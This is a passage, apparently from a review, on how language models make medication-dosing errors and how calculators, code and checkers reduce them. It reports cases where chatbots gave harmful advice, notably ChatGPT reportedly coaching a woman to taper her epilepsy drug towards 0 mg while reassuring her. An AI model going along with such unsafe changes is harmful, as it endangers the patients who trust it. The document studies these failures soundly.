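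The group gave individual patients' records to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and asked it to find problems with each patient's medicines and propose a remedy. The model had no drug reference to consult, and it saw coded entries such as diagnoses and prescriptions but not the doctors' free-text notes. The group picked 300 patients for review. Of these, 100 had prescriptions that matched a known warning sign, such as methotrexate without folic acid, and another 100 resembled them in age and number of medicines. The last 100 had no warning sign, and the model had flagged half of them. The group dropped 23 patients because of poor data, and a clinician with expertise in medication safety reviewed the model's answers for the remaining 277.

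The clinician found problems that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model flagged all 206. It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who had no such problem. But its full answer, covering all the problems and what to do about them, was right for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

The perfect detection score is probably inflated, because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging the case. When the group ran the model ten times on each patient, the model flagged patients it had first cleared in about 37% of the repeats. The clinician might have judged some cases differently after seeing one of those runs instead. Normand and colleagues estimate that seeing the model's answer first raised agreement by at least 8 percentage points.

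They counted 178 failures in 148 patients. Only 25 (14%) were factual errors, such as the claim that Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, contained the blood thinner clopidogrel. In the other 153, the model misjudged the patient's situation. For example, it recommended restarting all four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier.

The six-to-one ratio depends on how the group sorted the failures. It counted 30 misunderstandings of how British healthcare works as failures of context, but also described them as a gap in the model's knowledge. Counting them as missing knowledge instead lowers the ratio to about two to one.

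### The failures that concerned a dose

The paper describes 45 of the failures individually, and five of them concern the size of a dose.

| Prescription in the record | Model's advice | What was wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban 5 mg twice a day, man of 68 with raised creatinine | Reduce the dose | The rule also requires an age over 80 or a weight under 60 kg | Rule |
| Citalopram 30 mg a day, man of 49 | Treat the dose as too high, with 20 mg as the maximum over age 45 | The maximum for him is 40 mg | Rule |
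| Ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg | Stop the 1.25 mg tablet as a duplicate | The doctor intended 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides | Input |
| Perindopril 4 mg and 2 mg | Replace both with one 6 mg tablet | No 6 mg tablet exists | Input |
| Venlafaxine 225 mg once a day and 150 mg twice a day | Stop both, because they total 525 mg a day | The first prescription had replaced the second | Input |

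The citalopram error resembles a real rule in British guidance, which sets a 20 mg maximum for people over 65. In the venlafaxine case, the model calculated correctly (225 + 2 × 150 = 525) but from the wrong inputs, like the parent who reads 22 lb as 22 kg. The patient, who was pregnant, was taking only 225 mg and, according to her record, was not taking the two prescriptions together.

The model treated the ramipril and perindopril tablets as mistakes, even though its instructions explained that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose that no single one provides. GPT-5.6-terra similarly approved forbidden doses on DoseBench, even with the drug label in the prompt.

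In two more of the 45 cases, the model advised stopping the antidepressants amitriptyline and duloxetine abruptly, although both must be reduced gradually. Another two cases involve a risk score. In one, the model recommended the blood thinner apixaban for a frail 83-year-old without first calculating the patient's bleeding risk.

The other risk score case is open to dispute. The clinician faulted the model for recommending a statin to a woman whose QRISK2 score, a British estimate of the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, was 7.8%, below the 10% threshold for treatment. But her record listed ischaemic heart disease, and QRISK2 is meant for people who don't yet have it. British guidance recommends a statin for those who do, whatever their score. If that diagnosis was right, the model was right to recommend a statin, and its mistake was to choose 20 mg when the usual dose for such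 patients is 80 mg. The study had only one reviewer, and a second might have caught this.

Five of 45 cases is 11%, but the group chose the cases to illustrate types of failure, so the 11% can't be applied to all 178 failures. The paper's counts allow a rough estimate. Of the 30 misunderstandings of British healthcare, 11 concerned the healthcare system more generally, which leaves 19 involving duplicate prescriptions. For four other patients, the model advised stopping a medicine abruptly. These 23 failures are 13% of the total. Adding the 11 cases in which the model applied a wrong guideline threshold raises the share to 19%, though only some of those concerned a dose. The true share is probably between a tenth and a fifth.

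None of the 45 cases involves a unit or arithmetic error. This is weak evidence about the model's arithmetic, because reviewing adults' existing prescriptions requires very little calculation. Most of these medicines come in fixed doses, whereas staff on a children's ward calculate many doses from body weight.

A clinician also judged what would happen if someone followed the faulty advice without checking it. About 48% of the failures would have caused no harm and 44% mild harm. In one case that could have caused severe harm, the model recommended immediately stopping verapamil, a heart drug, without accounting for why the patient was taking it. There is often time to correct errors in long-term medicines, so these proportions shouldn't be applied to insulin or anaesthetics.

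The model did worse on patients who took more medicines. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. Longer reasoning did not clearly help. In a separate automated comparison, the model scored 0.435 at high reasoning effort and 0.459 at medium, a difference that could be due to chance. The group compared only open models, all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

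### OpenEvidence and its dosing error

OpenEvidence, which matched the experts most often in Hambrick and colleagues' antibiotic cases, is a search and decision-support tool for clinicians. The company claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it, according to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) cites its reported use in hundreds of millions of consultations.

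Jessica Bergsbaken, who teaches at the school, and four colleagues asked the tool specific questions about drug treatment and published the results in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. The tool made dosing errors for a heart medicine, including recommending a dose that the school calls dangerously high. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from a Wisconsin association of health librarians, points out that earlier research had largely overlooked this second kind of error. It matters for doses too, because a clinician may trust a dose that has a reference beside it without opening the source.

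These findings don't contradict the tool's 94% agreement with experts on antibiotics, which came from only three cases. With heavy use, a low error rate can also still produce many errors. If 1% of 100 million consultations included a request for a dose, and 0.1% of those answers were dangerously wrong, clinicians would have received 1,000 dangerous answers, although any one clinician might use the tool for years without seeing one.

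Bergsbaken's group tested an earlier version of the tool. Their paper was out by June 2026, and the company released three new models that September. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The newer models may well avoid the error with the heart medicine, but this score is poor evidence of that because choosing from a list of answers is easier than producing a dose.

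Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, describes OpenEvidence's offer to connect its tool to hospitals' record systems for free. The company says more than 60% of queries at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, now draw on the patient's chart. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, points out that the company's announcement gives no data on accuracy. The connection removes one source of input errors because doctors no longer have to type in a weight or creatinine level, but the tool can also encounter records like the one with two venlafaxine prescriptions.

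Companies have begun to publish their own dosing tests. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) covers research by the clinical AI company Doximity, which found many dosing errors in general-purpose models and fewer in its own dose verification tool. The errors may be real, but Doximity has an obvious interest in the result because it was comparing its own product with rivals.

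### Two publicised harms

In early 2026 a 31-year-old woman from Seattle with severe epilepsy died after reducing her dose of lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, ChatGPT helped her cut the dose from 400 mg towards zero and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors said the reduction was unsafe and could trigger seizures. The cause of death, according to the article, was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

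Her parents are suing OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT misled her. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, also describes the chatbot as coaching her to stop the drug. According to Ethnos' *«Επιμένεις στα 0 mg»* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI replied that it has since withdrawn GPT-4o, the model she used. It is harder to establish that the advice caused her death than that her dose changed, because stopping seizure medicine raises the risk of sudden death, but people who take it as prescribed also die this way.

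Nothing in these accounts points to a miscalculation. The danger was the goal of 0 mg, and a perfectly calculated schedule of reductions would still have taken her there. The same model, GPT-4o, answered all nine of Levin and colleagues' dosing questions correctly in 2024, so such a test is a poor measure of whether a model will support an unsafe change of dose. The dosing tests also mostly used single questions, while she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025.

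The second case involved the wrong substance. In 2025 the doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital with paranoia and later hallucinated. His blood contained about 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper normal limit.

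The doctors established the poisoning, but they never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so his own account is the only evidence that it influenced his decision. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. It could have given the same answer to a question about cleaning products. This case doesn't involve a miscalculated dose either, although newspapers and safety campaigns may well cite both as AI medication errors.

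### Why incident reports don't give an error rate

A single well-documented case can prove that bad advice reached someone and show how that person came to act on it. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would also need to know how many people asked similar questions and how many errors went unreported. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = questions asked × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers that someone reports

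The error rate can't be calculated from reports of wrong doses alone, because both the number of dosing questions and the share of errors that people report are unknown. Suppose a safety body receives ten reports, and people report one in every hundred wrong answers. There were then about 1,000 wrong answers, which is an error rate of 1% if users asked 100,000 dosing questions, but 0.01% if they asked 10 million.

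Some kinds of error are also less likely to be reported than others. A child who gets 2.2 times the right dose of paracetamol once will usually be fine, and the parent may never find out. If the parent does call a poison centre, the staff will ask how much the child took, but they may not learn that a chatbot suggested the amount. The reports could therefore include few of the unit errors that matter most for dosing, even if those errors are common among users.

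The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that its database of medical device reports cannot show how often a problem occurs. Many general-purpose chatbots also fall outside the FDA's rules for medical devices. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. That ranking reflects its experts' judgement of the danger, so it doesn't show how many dosing errors occur.

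*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians used a language model during real visits. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs, all from red alerts, which the model raised when it classified something in the clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. They rated 31 outputs as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 11 as both unsafe and inappropriate, or 4.2% in all. This rate applies only to red alerts and covers every kind of advice, not just doses.

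The clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these visits and partly followed it in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinicians' own decisions unjustified in 71.6%, far more often than they found fault with the model's advice. The trial found no evidence that access to the model changed how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase or decrease.

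## Experiments with formulas, code and calculators

Developers can stop a language model from miscalculating a dose by having other software do the arithmetic. The experiments differ mainly in how many of the other steps the model still performs.

### What the model hands over

In the simplest design, the model writes a short program for each question and a computer runs it. The arithmetic is exact, but the model supplies every number. If the program for the feverish child who weighs 22 lb leaves out the conversion from pounds to kilograms, the answer is still 2.2 times the right dose.

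A ready-made calculator uses a rule that a person or another program has already written. The model picks the calculator from a list, fills in the fields (weight 22, unit lb, strength 160 mg in 5 mL) and passes on the result. It can still pick the wrong calculator, fill in a field incorrectly, miscopy the answer or never call the calculator.

In the strictest design, the model only extracts the parameters. A program prompts the model for the values in a fixed format, runs the calculator and displays the result, so the model cannot skip the calculation or change its outcome.

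| Step | Model writes code | Model calls a calculator | Model only extracts values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule | Model | Model, from a list | Program |
| State the rule correctly | Model | Calculator's maker | Calculator's maker |
| Find the values and their units | Model | Model | Model |
| Convert units | Model's code | Calculator, if it accepts several units | Calculator, if it accepts several units |
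| Calculate | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| State the result | Model | Model | Program |

Real systems combine these designs. In *LabFactory* (2026), the model picks the calculation from a catalogue of 55, extracts each value with the passage that supports it, and calls the calculator. Unit and plausibility checks send suspicious values back to be extracted again. Such a check should catch a creatinine of 124 mg/dL, but it would catch the misread weight of 22 kg only if it also used the child's age.

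### Dedicated calculators compared with code and retrieval

In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025) first tested ChatGPT on 48 medical calculations, and it got a third of 212 trials wrong. They then ran 10,000 trials with Llama and GPT models to compare three kinds of help. The first was retrieval, in which software finds relevant reference text and adds it to the prompt. The second was a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, and the third was a set of dedicated calculators called OpenMedCalc. The team explains in *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math* that it built its own calculators because a model could not operate the forms that sites such as MDCalc provide for human users.

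The dedicated calculators helped most, reducing the error rate from 88% to 16% for the Llama models and from 64% to 4.8% for the GPT models. Neither retrieval nor code alone did as well, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research*.

The 13-fold drop for GPT starts from a very high error rate, almost twice ChatGPT's in the first test, so a ChatGPT user can't infer from it how much a calculator would help. The team's summary, that accuracy rose from 33% to over 95%, roughly fits the GPT models (36% to 95.2%), but the Llama models reached only 84%. All of these models are now old, and even GPT's lower error rate of 4.8% is about one wrong answer in 21.

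Code probably helped less because it fixes only the arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write programs for 55 medical calculators without looking up the rules, then ran the programs with the correct patient values already filled in. This ruled out errors from misreading a note or doing sums incorrectly. None of the programs crashed, but 281 of the 1,100 answers (25.5%) were wrong because the model had put a wrong formula, threshold, unit convention or rounding rule into the code. GPT-5.5 is far newer than the models in Goodell's trials, so those models presumably made at least as many such mistakes.

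### Code written for each question

The benefit of code also depends on the type of calculator. In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) had GPT-4 write a program for each case in the original MedCalc-Bench after seeing one sample program. It scored 52.9% overall, barely above the 50.9% it had reached by writing out its steps after a worked example. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 90.5% for physical measurements, but fell from 33.8% to 23.2% for risk scores and from 27.5% to 11.3% for severity scores.

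Risk scores need little more than addition, so code has few arithmetic errors to prevent. Writing code may also have left the model less room to weigh the evidence for each symptom or illness. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 did better with code on diagnosis scores, which also add up points.

GPT-3.5, a weaker model, dropped from 34.9% to 22.8% when it wrote code. Part of that drop may have occurred because the worked example in the original test used the same calculator as the question and so revealed the rule, which a sample program for another calculator would not do. Without examples, both models scored higher with code than when they wrote out their steps. In the published results that Krohn-Grimberghe collected, GPT-4 rose from 37.9% to 48.5% and GPT-3.5 from 23.7% to 30.3%.

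In their main experiment, Ming and colleagues trained small open models on 9,766 practice cases. One copy of each model learned to give the answer directly, and another learned to write a program that calculates it. Llama 3 8B scored 33.4% with direct answers and 54.4% with programs, and Mistral-7B scored 37.3% and 57.9%. The gain for Llama was largest on laboratory values, where accuracy rose from 19.3% to 66.3%. The practice programs stated each formula in a comment, so the models learned the formulas as well as how to use code for the arithmetic, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

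The group then trained the models further on pairs of faulty and correct programs. It sorted the resulting programs by hand and found that those with a wrong value, coefficient or constant had fallen from 360 to 312, but those that lacked a step, had an unneeded one or failed to run had risen from 87 to 144. Ming and colleagues call the first kind of error minor because it changes little of the code, so a missing factor of 2.2 in a dosing program would count as minor.

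### A library of calculators written by a model

Zhong and colleagues' full system writes one program for each calculator and reuses it for every patient who needs that calculator. Software first retrieves the calculator's rule from medical calculator websites, and a language model turns it into a specification that lists the inputs, formula, special conditions and output. GPT-5.5 then writes a program from the specification and tests it on eight practice cases with known answers. If the program crashes or gives a wrong answer, GPT-5.5 receives the expected and actual results and can revise it, for up to four rounds.

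Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fills in a form for each patient. The form specifies each field's type and allowed units. The 55 forms have 328 required fields. The model must give each measurement with its unit and leave a field empty if the note doesn't support a value. The group trained Qwen3-8B for this task and put three completed forms in each prompt. Each case took about 2.6 seconds to process.

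The system got 86.7% of the 1,100 cases in MedCalc-Bench Verified right. The group also tested versions with parts removed.

| Version | Correct | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 86.7% | |
| Qwen3-8B without special training | 83.7% | 3.0 |
| No form and no completed examples | 79.2% | 7.6 |
| Calculators written without retrieval or repair | 73.3% | 13.5 |
| No calculators, trained Qwen3-8B answers directly | 69.5% | 17.3 |

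Calculators that GPT-5.5 wrote from memory raised the small model's score by only 3.8 percentage points. Retrieving the rules and repairing the programs added another 13.5 points. Most of the calculators' benefit therefore seems to come from getting the rule right, and fairly little from exact arithmetic.

That conclusion is weaker because the small model had trained on practice cases for the same 55 calculators. It had probably learned many of the rules, which made it a strong baseline for programs written from memory. The repair step also compared the programs with the benchmark's own answers, so some of the 13.5 points must come from matching the benchmark's rounding and date conventions, which would matter less in a clinic. Zhong and colleagues did not test retrieval and repair separately, so either could account for most of the gain, and they did not test the system on calculators outside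 the 55.

The system's score also depended on which model wrote the calculators. With the same retrieval and repair, it scored 82.8% with programs from GPT-5.3-Codex and 76.2% with programs from Qwen3.5-Plus. Programs from these two weaker models also crashed on 4 and 21 cases, respectively. A crash is safer than a wrong dose, since a nurse who gets no answer will work out the dose another way.

A strong model that writes its own code for each case did about as well as the full system. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.24% with Python, averaged over five runs, and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.24%. Sonnet scored half a point lower than Zhong and colleagues' system, a difference of about five cases that could easily be chance. The two approaches probably fail on different cases, because Sonnet is much better than Qwen3-8B at interpreting text but had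 to recall each rule itself. All the runs in Anthropic's comparison used Python, so they don't show how much Python contributed.

### Errors between extraction and calculation

Zhong and colleagues attribute 66 of the full system's 146 wrong answers to the generated calculators, because every extracted value in those cases matched the annotation. But when they ran the same calculators on the annotated values, only 56 of the 1,100 answers were wrong. So in at least ten of those 66 cases, the calculator gave the right answer with the annotated values and a wrong answer with extracted values that counted as identical, which suggests a further cause.

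Most likely, the small model wrote some values, perhaps a unit or a date, in a form that the scoring accepted but the program interpreted differently. A developer who tested the extraction and the calculators separately would have found nothing wrong in these cases. *LabFactory* tests for this by running whole questions through the system with different phrasings, field orders and spellings of units, in addition to feeding correct values straight into each calculator.

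Developers can also leave unit guidance out of the material they supply. In the open-book experiment on MedCalc-Bench, Krohn-Grimberghe forgot to include guidance on unit conversion with the formulas and noticed only at the end, while examining the 58 questions that GPT-5.2 had got wrong. Four of those errors came from conflicts between the unit in the note and the unit used for the reference answer.

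### The hydrocortisone error

One of the 66 is the conversion of 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone to dexamethasone, in which the program mistook the drug for cortisone. Doctors convert between steroids with a table of equivalent doses. MDCalc's *Updated Steroid Conversion Calculator* treats 20 mg of hydrocortisone, 25 mg of cortisone and 0.75 mg of dexamethasone as equivalent. The correct calculation and the one that the generated program made differ only in the last number:

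- Correct: 162.935 × 0.75 ÷ 20 = 6.11 mg
- Program: 162.935 × 0.75 ÷ 25 = 4.89 mg

The program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter one, the program always treated hydrocortisone as cortisone. Searching for "hydrocortisone" first would fix this. Without the fix, a patient who switches from hydrocortisone to dexamethasone would get 20% too little dexamethasone. If the program searches for the new drug in the same way, a patient who switches from dexamethasone to hydrocortisone would get 25% too much hydrocortisone.

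Testing on eight practice cases could miss this fault. MDCalc's table lists eight steroids. If each case used two of them at random, a set of eight cases would include no hydrocortisone about one time in ten. The fault could also have appeared in testing and remained after all four rounds of repair. Testing every drug in the table once would have revealed it with only a few more cases.

The benchmark's reference answer, 6.029 mg, is slightly wrong too. It equals 162.935 × 0.037, but the exact conversion factor is 0.75 ÷ 20, or 0.0375. The benchmark's code appears to have rounded the factor to three decimals before multiplying, and Krohn-Grimberghe lists intermediate rounding among the steroid calculator's faults. Python would round 0.0375 down to 0.037 because it stores the number as a binary value very slightly below 0.0375. The 1.3% error is harmless, and the correct answer, 6.11 mg, still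 passes because it is within the benchmark's 5% tolerance.

Such faults become harder to find as a library grows. For *AgentMD*, a language model built 2,164 calculators from the medical literature, and quality checks found them just over 85% accurate. The library could therefore contain around 300 faulty calculators, and a hospital would need to know which ones they are, which it can't learn from the average. Even so, AgentMD answered 87.7% of a set of risk questions correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone.

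### Choosing and chaining calculators

A doctor's question may require several calculators without naming any of them, and some calculators need the result of another. For example, an antibiotic's dose may depend on kidney function, and the estimate of kidney function may depend on ideal weight.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *MeNTi*, built a system that gives a model 281 medical tools it can use in sequence. The model picks a calculator and, if a value has the wrong unit, calls a second tool to convert it before filling in the field. The researchers tested the system on 100 cases prepared by physicians and reported significant improvements.

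In *MedCalc-Pro*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) later compared MeNTi with their own system on 2,268 cases and 77 calculators. Their system rewrites the doctor's question in several ways, searches for matching calculators, has the model choose among them and works out which must run first. Before a calculator runs, the system checks that each value is present, has the right type and unit, and agrees with the patient's record. They ran each system with six models, including GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

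| Task | Cases | MeNTi, best model | Zhao and colleagues' system, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calculator, named in the question | 1,048 | 58.5% | 80.2% |
| Several calculators, not named | 1,158 | 28.3% | 59.5% |
| A calculator that needs another's result | 62 | 61.3% | 83.9% |

The better system scored about 20 percentage points lower when it had to use several unnamed calculators instead of one named calculator. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to extraction and unstable execution, but their own table of errors suggests the main problem was choosing calculators. On the task with several calculators, 883 of the 1,120 errors (79%) were missing, wrong or surplus calculators, while 116 were wrong values and 55 were unit conversion errors. These counts are only a rough guide, because the paper describes a manual review of 50 error cases but the table contains more than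 2,000 errors.

The score of 83.9% on chained calculators (52 of 62 cases) has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The researchers had also selected patients whose records contained the details needed for every step, so the score does not show that chains are easy. With gpt-oss-120b, the system got 47 of the 62 final results right, and 40 when the researchers removed the checks on the extracted values.

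Other systems did much worse on these chains. ReAct, a general method in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, got 82% of the intermediate results right with GPT-5-mini but only 26% of the final ones. A system that Wang and colleagues had built to retrieve formulas for MedCalc-Bench scored up to 76.7% when the question named the calculator. It scored zero on the chained cases with all six models because it could not find the right formula from a description of the clinical goal.

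### Looking up the patient's data

*MedMCP-Calc* also requires the model to find the patient's data. The model has to write database queries to get the inputs, and it can search the web for a rule and run Python. Claude Opus 4.5 got 33.9% of the calculations right. In one example, a doctor asks about a patient with chest pain: how ill the patient is, how likely a heart attack is, when to do an invasive procedure and how much the contrast dye might harm the kidneys. The doctor doesn't name any calculators, but the reference answer uses four.

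Scores for the separate steps show that errors began well before the arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.5 chose 66.7% of the required calculators and found 71.1% of the required inputs, both at or near the top among general-purpose models. Most models rarely used the calculation tools. GPT-5 ran Python about once every 17 tasks, whereas Opus ran it about four times per task.

The researchers tried to change this by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,000 practice scenarios that made heavy use of tools. The trained model, CalcMate-4B, ran Python more than seven times per task. Training raised the share of required inputs it found from 9.3% to 71.1%, but the share of calculations it got right rose only from 3.1% to 15.0%. CalcMate-4B found as many inputs as Opus 4.5 and used Python almost twice as often, but got fewer than half as many results right. Frequent tool calls are therefore not a reliable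 sign that the answers are right.

### Which errors tools remove, leave and add

| Kind of error | Removed | Left | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Nearly all, once the tool runs | Sums the model does without the tool | |
| Rule | Misremembered formulas, if the calculator is correct | Wrong choice of calculator, and wrong formulas in code the model writes | Faults in a generated calculator |
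| Unit | Wrong conversion, if the calculator converts correctly | Right number with the wrong unit label | Units that the program interprets differently |
| Input | | Missing, misread or outdated values | Results lost or changed between chained calculators |
| Wording | Miscopied results, if a program displays them | Unclear or misleading explanations | |

Tools affect rule errors more than other kinds of error. A model that answers from memory may use the right factor for one patient and the wrong one for the next. A fault in a shared calculator affects every patient, but one correction fixes it for all of them. This is a reason to prefer ready-made calculators to newly written code, as long as someone maintains the calculators.

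Input errors remain in every design, and final scores can hide them. Zhao and colleagues' system, using gpt-oss-120b, got 80.2% of answers right on the single-calculator task but only 53.6% on their measure of extraction. Ming and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to count how often an intensive care patient's readings crossed a threshold. The model gave the right count 97.0% of the time but scored only 59.4% for extracting the relevant readings. Some of these mismatches may concern only the form of a value. In others, a wrong value may have happened not to change the answer, but the same mistake could change another patient's dose.

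The experiments hardly test wording because they score only the number, not the sentence that a patient or nurse would read. They also provide little evidence about ordinary dosing, such as doses by body weight or 24-hour limits. A calculator could easily apply a 24-hour limit if a language model extracted the times of the earlier doses, which Kousar and colleagues' simple program failed to do. None of these studies tested that combination on questions about the next dose.

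## Experiments with checking the answer

A calculator given the wrong weight will return a wrong dose, so the result still needs to be checked. A developer can ask the same model again, take a vote across several runs, or have a second model or program check the result. A hospital can have a person check it. Researchers have tried all of these methods, but rarely on the same doses.

### Why independence matters

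Suppose an assistant gets 2% of doses wrong and a checker misses 30% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 doses, 200 are wrong. The checker catches 140 and misses 60, or 0.6% of all doses. But if all 200 errors come from a wrong formula that the checker also uses, the checker will reach the same wrong doses and falsely reassure the user, and all 200 will get through.

Most real cases lie in between. Let p be the share of doses that are wrong, s the share of those that the checker gets wrong for the same reason, and m the share of the remaining errors that it misses:

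share that gets through = p × (s + (1 − s) × m)

If half of the errors have a cause that the checker shares, and the checker misses all of those and 30% of the rest, an initial error rate of 2% falls to 2% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 1.3%. Adding another checker of the same kind lowers it only to 1.09%, and adding more can't bring it below 1%. A checker that gets the rule or the weight from a different source can bring the rate below 1%, because it can catch some of the errors that the others miss.

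Checkers also raise false alarms. If this one flags 5% of the 9,800 correct doses, it raises 490 false alarms in addition to catching 140 real errors, so only 22% of its alarms are correct.

### Asking the same model again

Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, asked four chatbots whether 60 invented children's cases contained a medication error, and repeated the test two weeks later. In English, Microsoft Copilot changed its answer on six cases. It had been wrong on eight the first time, and its average accuracy over all its runs was about the same, so roughly half the changes must have been corrections. Asking again would therefore have exposed about three of its eight mistakes, but also cast doubt on about three of its 52 correct answers.

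Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict on 18 cases. By the same reasoning, a second run would have exposed roughly half of its 14 mistakes, but would also have cast doubt on about a fifth of its correct verdicts. When a model's answers vary more between runs, a repeat exposes more of its errors, but a disagreement is weaker evidence of an error.

A developer can also show the model its own answer and ask it to look for mistakes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, models rechecked their work more readily after planted mathematical errors than after unit errors, so self-review may work best on the errors that a calculator already prevents. Telling the model what to look for may help more. The DoseBench checklist reduced false approvals, though it also made several models less accurate.

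### Putting several runs to a vote

Voting works well against random slips. If each run is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five runs will be wrong only 5.8% of the time. Suppose a model reads the child's 22 lb as 22 kg in one run out of five. Four runs give 150 mg, one gives 330 mg, and the vote gives the correct dose. But if the parent typed only "22" and the model always assumes kilograms, all five runs give 330 mg and voting can't correct the error.

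The result also depends on how the runs are combined. If four runs give the right dose of 150 mg and one gives 1,500 mg, the median is 150 mg, but the average is 420 mg, nearly three times the right dose.

Each DoseBench verdict was already a vote over five runs, and GPT-5.6-terra still gave false approvals. Voting could change little because 93.6% of the model's answers matched its most common one. Ye and colleagues also used a five-run vote to relabel MedCalc-Bench, and its results differed from physicians' judgments in some cases.

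A model's stated confidence would be an easier way to spot wrong doses if the model were less confident when wrong. Average confidence alone can't show whether it is. A model that gets 90 of 100 doses right and claims 90% confidence in every one is calibrated on average, but a pharmacist can't use those figures to pick out the ten wrong doses. There is little evidence comparing stated confidence on right and wrong doses.

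Agreement between runs is the nearest substitute, but it worked poorly for GPT-5.6-terra. Even if the model had been inconsistent only on the questions it got wrong, about 86% of its answers to those questions would still have matched between runs.

### What a range check catches

A range check is an automatic test that blocks or flags a dose outside preset limits. Hospitals build such limits into prescribing software and infusion pumps. The program only compares a number with the limits, so the result depends on which number it tests and where the limits come from. The table applies three sets of limits, chosen for illustration, to the one-year-old who should have 150 mg of paracetamol.

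| Error | Up to 1,000 mg, an adult maximum | 10–15 mg/kg of the recorded weight | 60–200 mg for a one-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule, 100 mg | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Old weight of 17 lb, 116 mg | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 22 lb read as 22 kg, 330 mg | Passes | Passes | Stopped |
| Tenfold error, 1,500 mg | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Only the age-based limit stops the 330 mg dose, because it does not depend on the misread weight.

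Tenfold errors are easier to catch, but some still pass a check on dose limits. A 6 kg baby should have 90 mg of paracetamol, and ten times that is 900 mg, which is still below the adult maximum. For insulin, 4 units and 40 units are both ordinary adult doses, so a limit wide enough for all adults would not catch a tenfold error between them. A dose ten times too low passes any check that has no lower limit.

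The program also has to check the volume that someone will measure out. If the 150 mg dose is correct but the decimal point slips in the conversion to millilitres, the result is 46.9 mL, and a check on the milligrams alone misses the error. To catch it, the program has to convert the volume back to milligrams (46.9 mL × 32 mg/mL), which gives about 1,500 mg. This check still misses errors the assistant makes afterwards, such as writing "4.7 teaspoons" instead of 4.7 mL.

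Narrower limits catch more errors and raise more false alarms. Doctors override as many as 95% of the alerts from rule-based prescribing software, according to Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*.

### Models as checkers of prescriptions

A language model can consider the diagnosis and the other medicines as well as the dose, which might spare staff some of those alerts. Ong's group planted 91 prescribing errors in 40 complex hospital cases from 16 specialties. Six pharmacists checked the cases with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

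In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 real prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital, both with and without Qwen3-14B, a small open model whose prompt included the package insert for each drug. Abu-Farha's group had planted one error in each of 30 of the children's cases and left the other 30 correct.

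| Study | Checker | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | Pharmacists alone | 54% | 48% of problems raised |
| | Pharmacists with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39% | 43% of problems raised |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 49% | 65% of problems raised |
| Liu and colleagues | Pharmacists alone | 45% | 6.0% of correct prescriptions |
| | Pharmacists with Qwen3-14B | 2% | 3.3% of correct prescriptions |
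| | Qwen3-14B alone | 0% | 9.9% of correct prescriptions |
| Abu-Farha and colleagues, in English | Copilot | 3% | 23% of correct cases |
| | GPT-5 | 10% | 27% of correct cases |
| | GPT-4o | 27% | 20% of correct cases |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 37% of correct cases |

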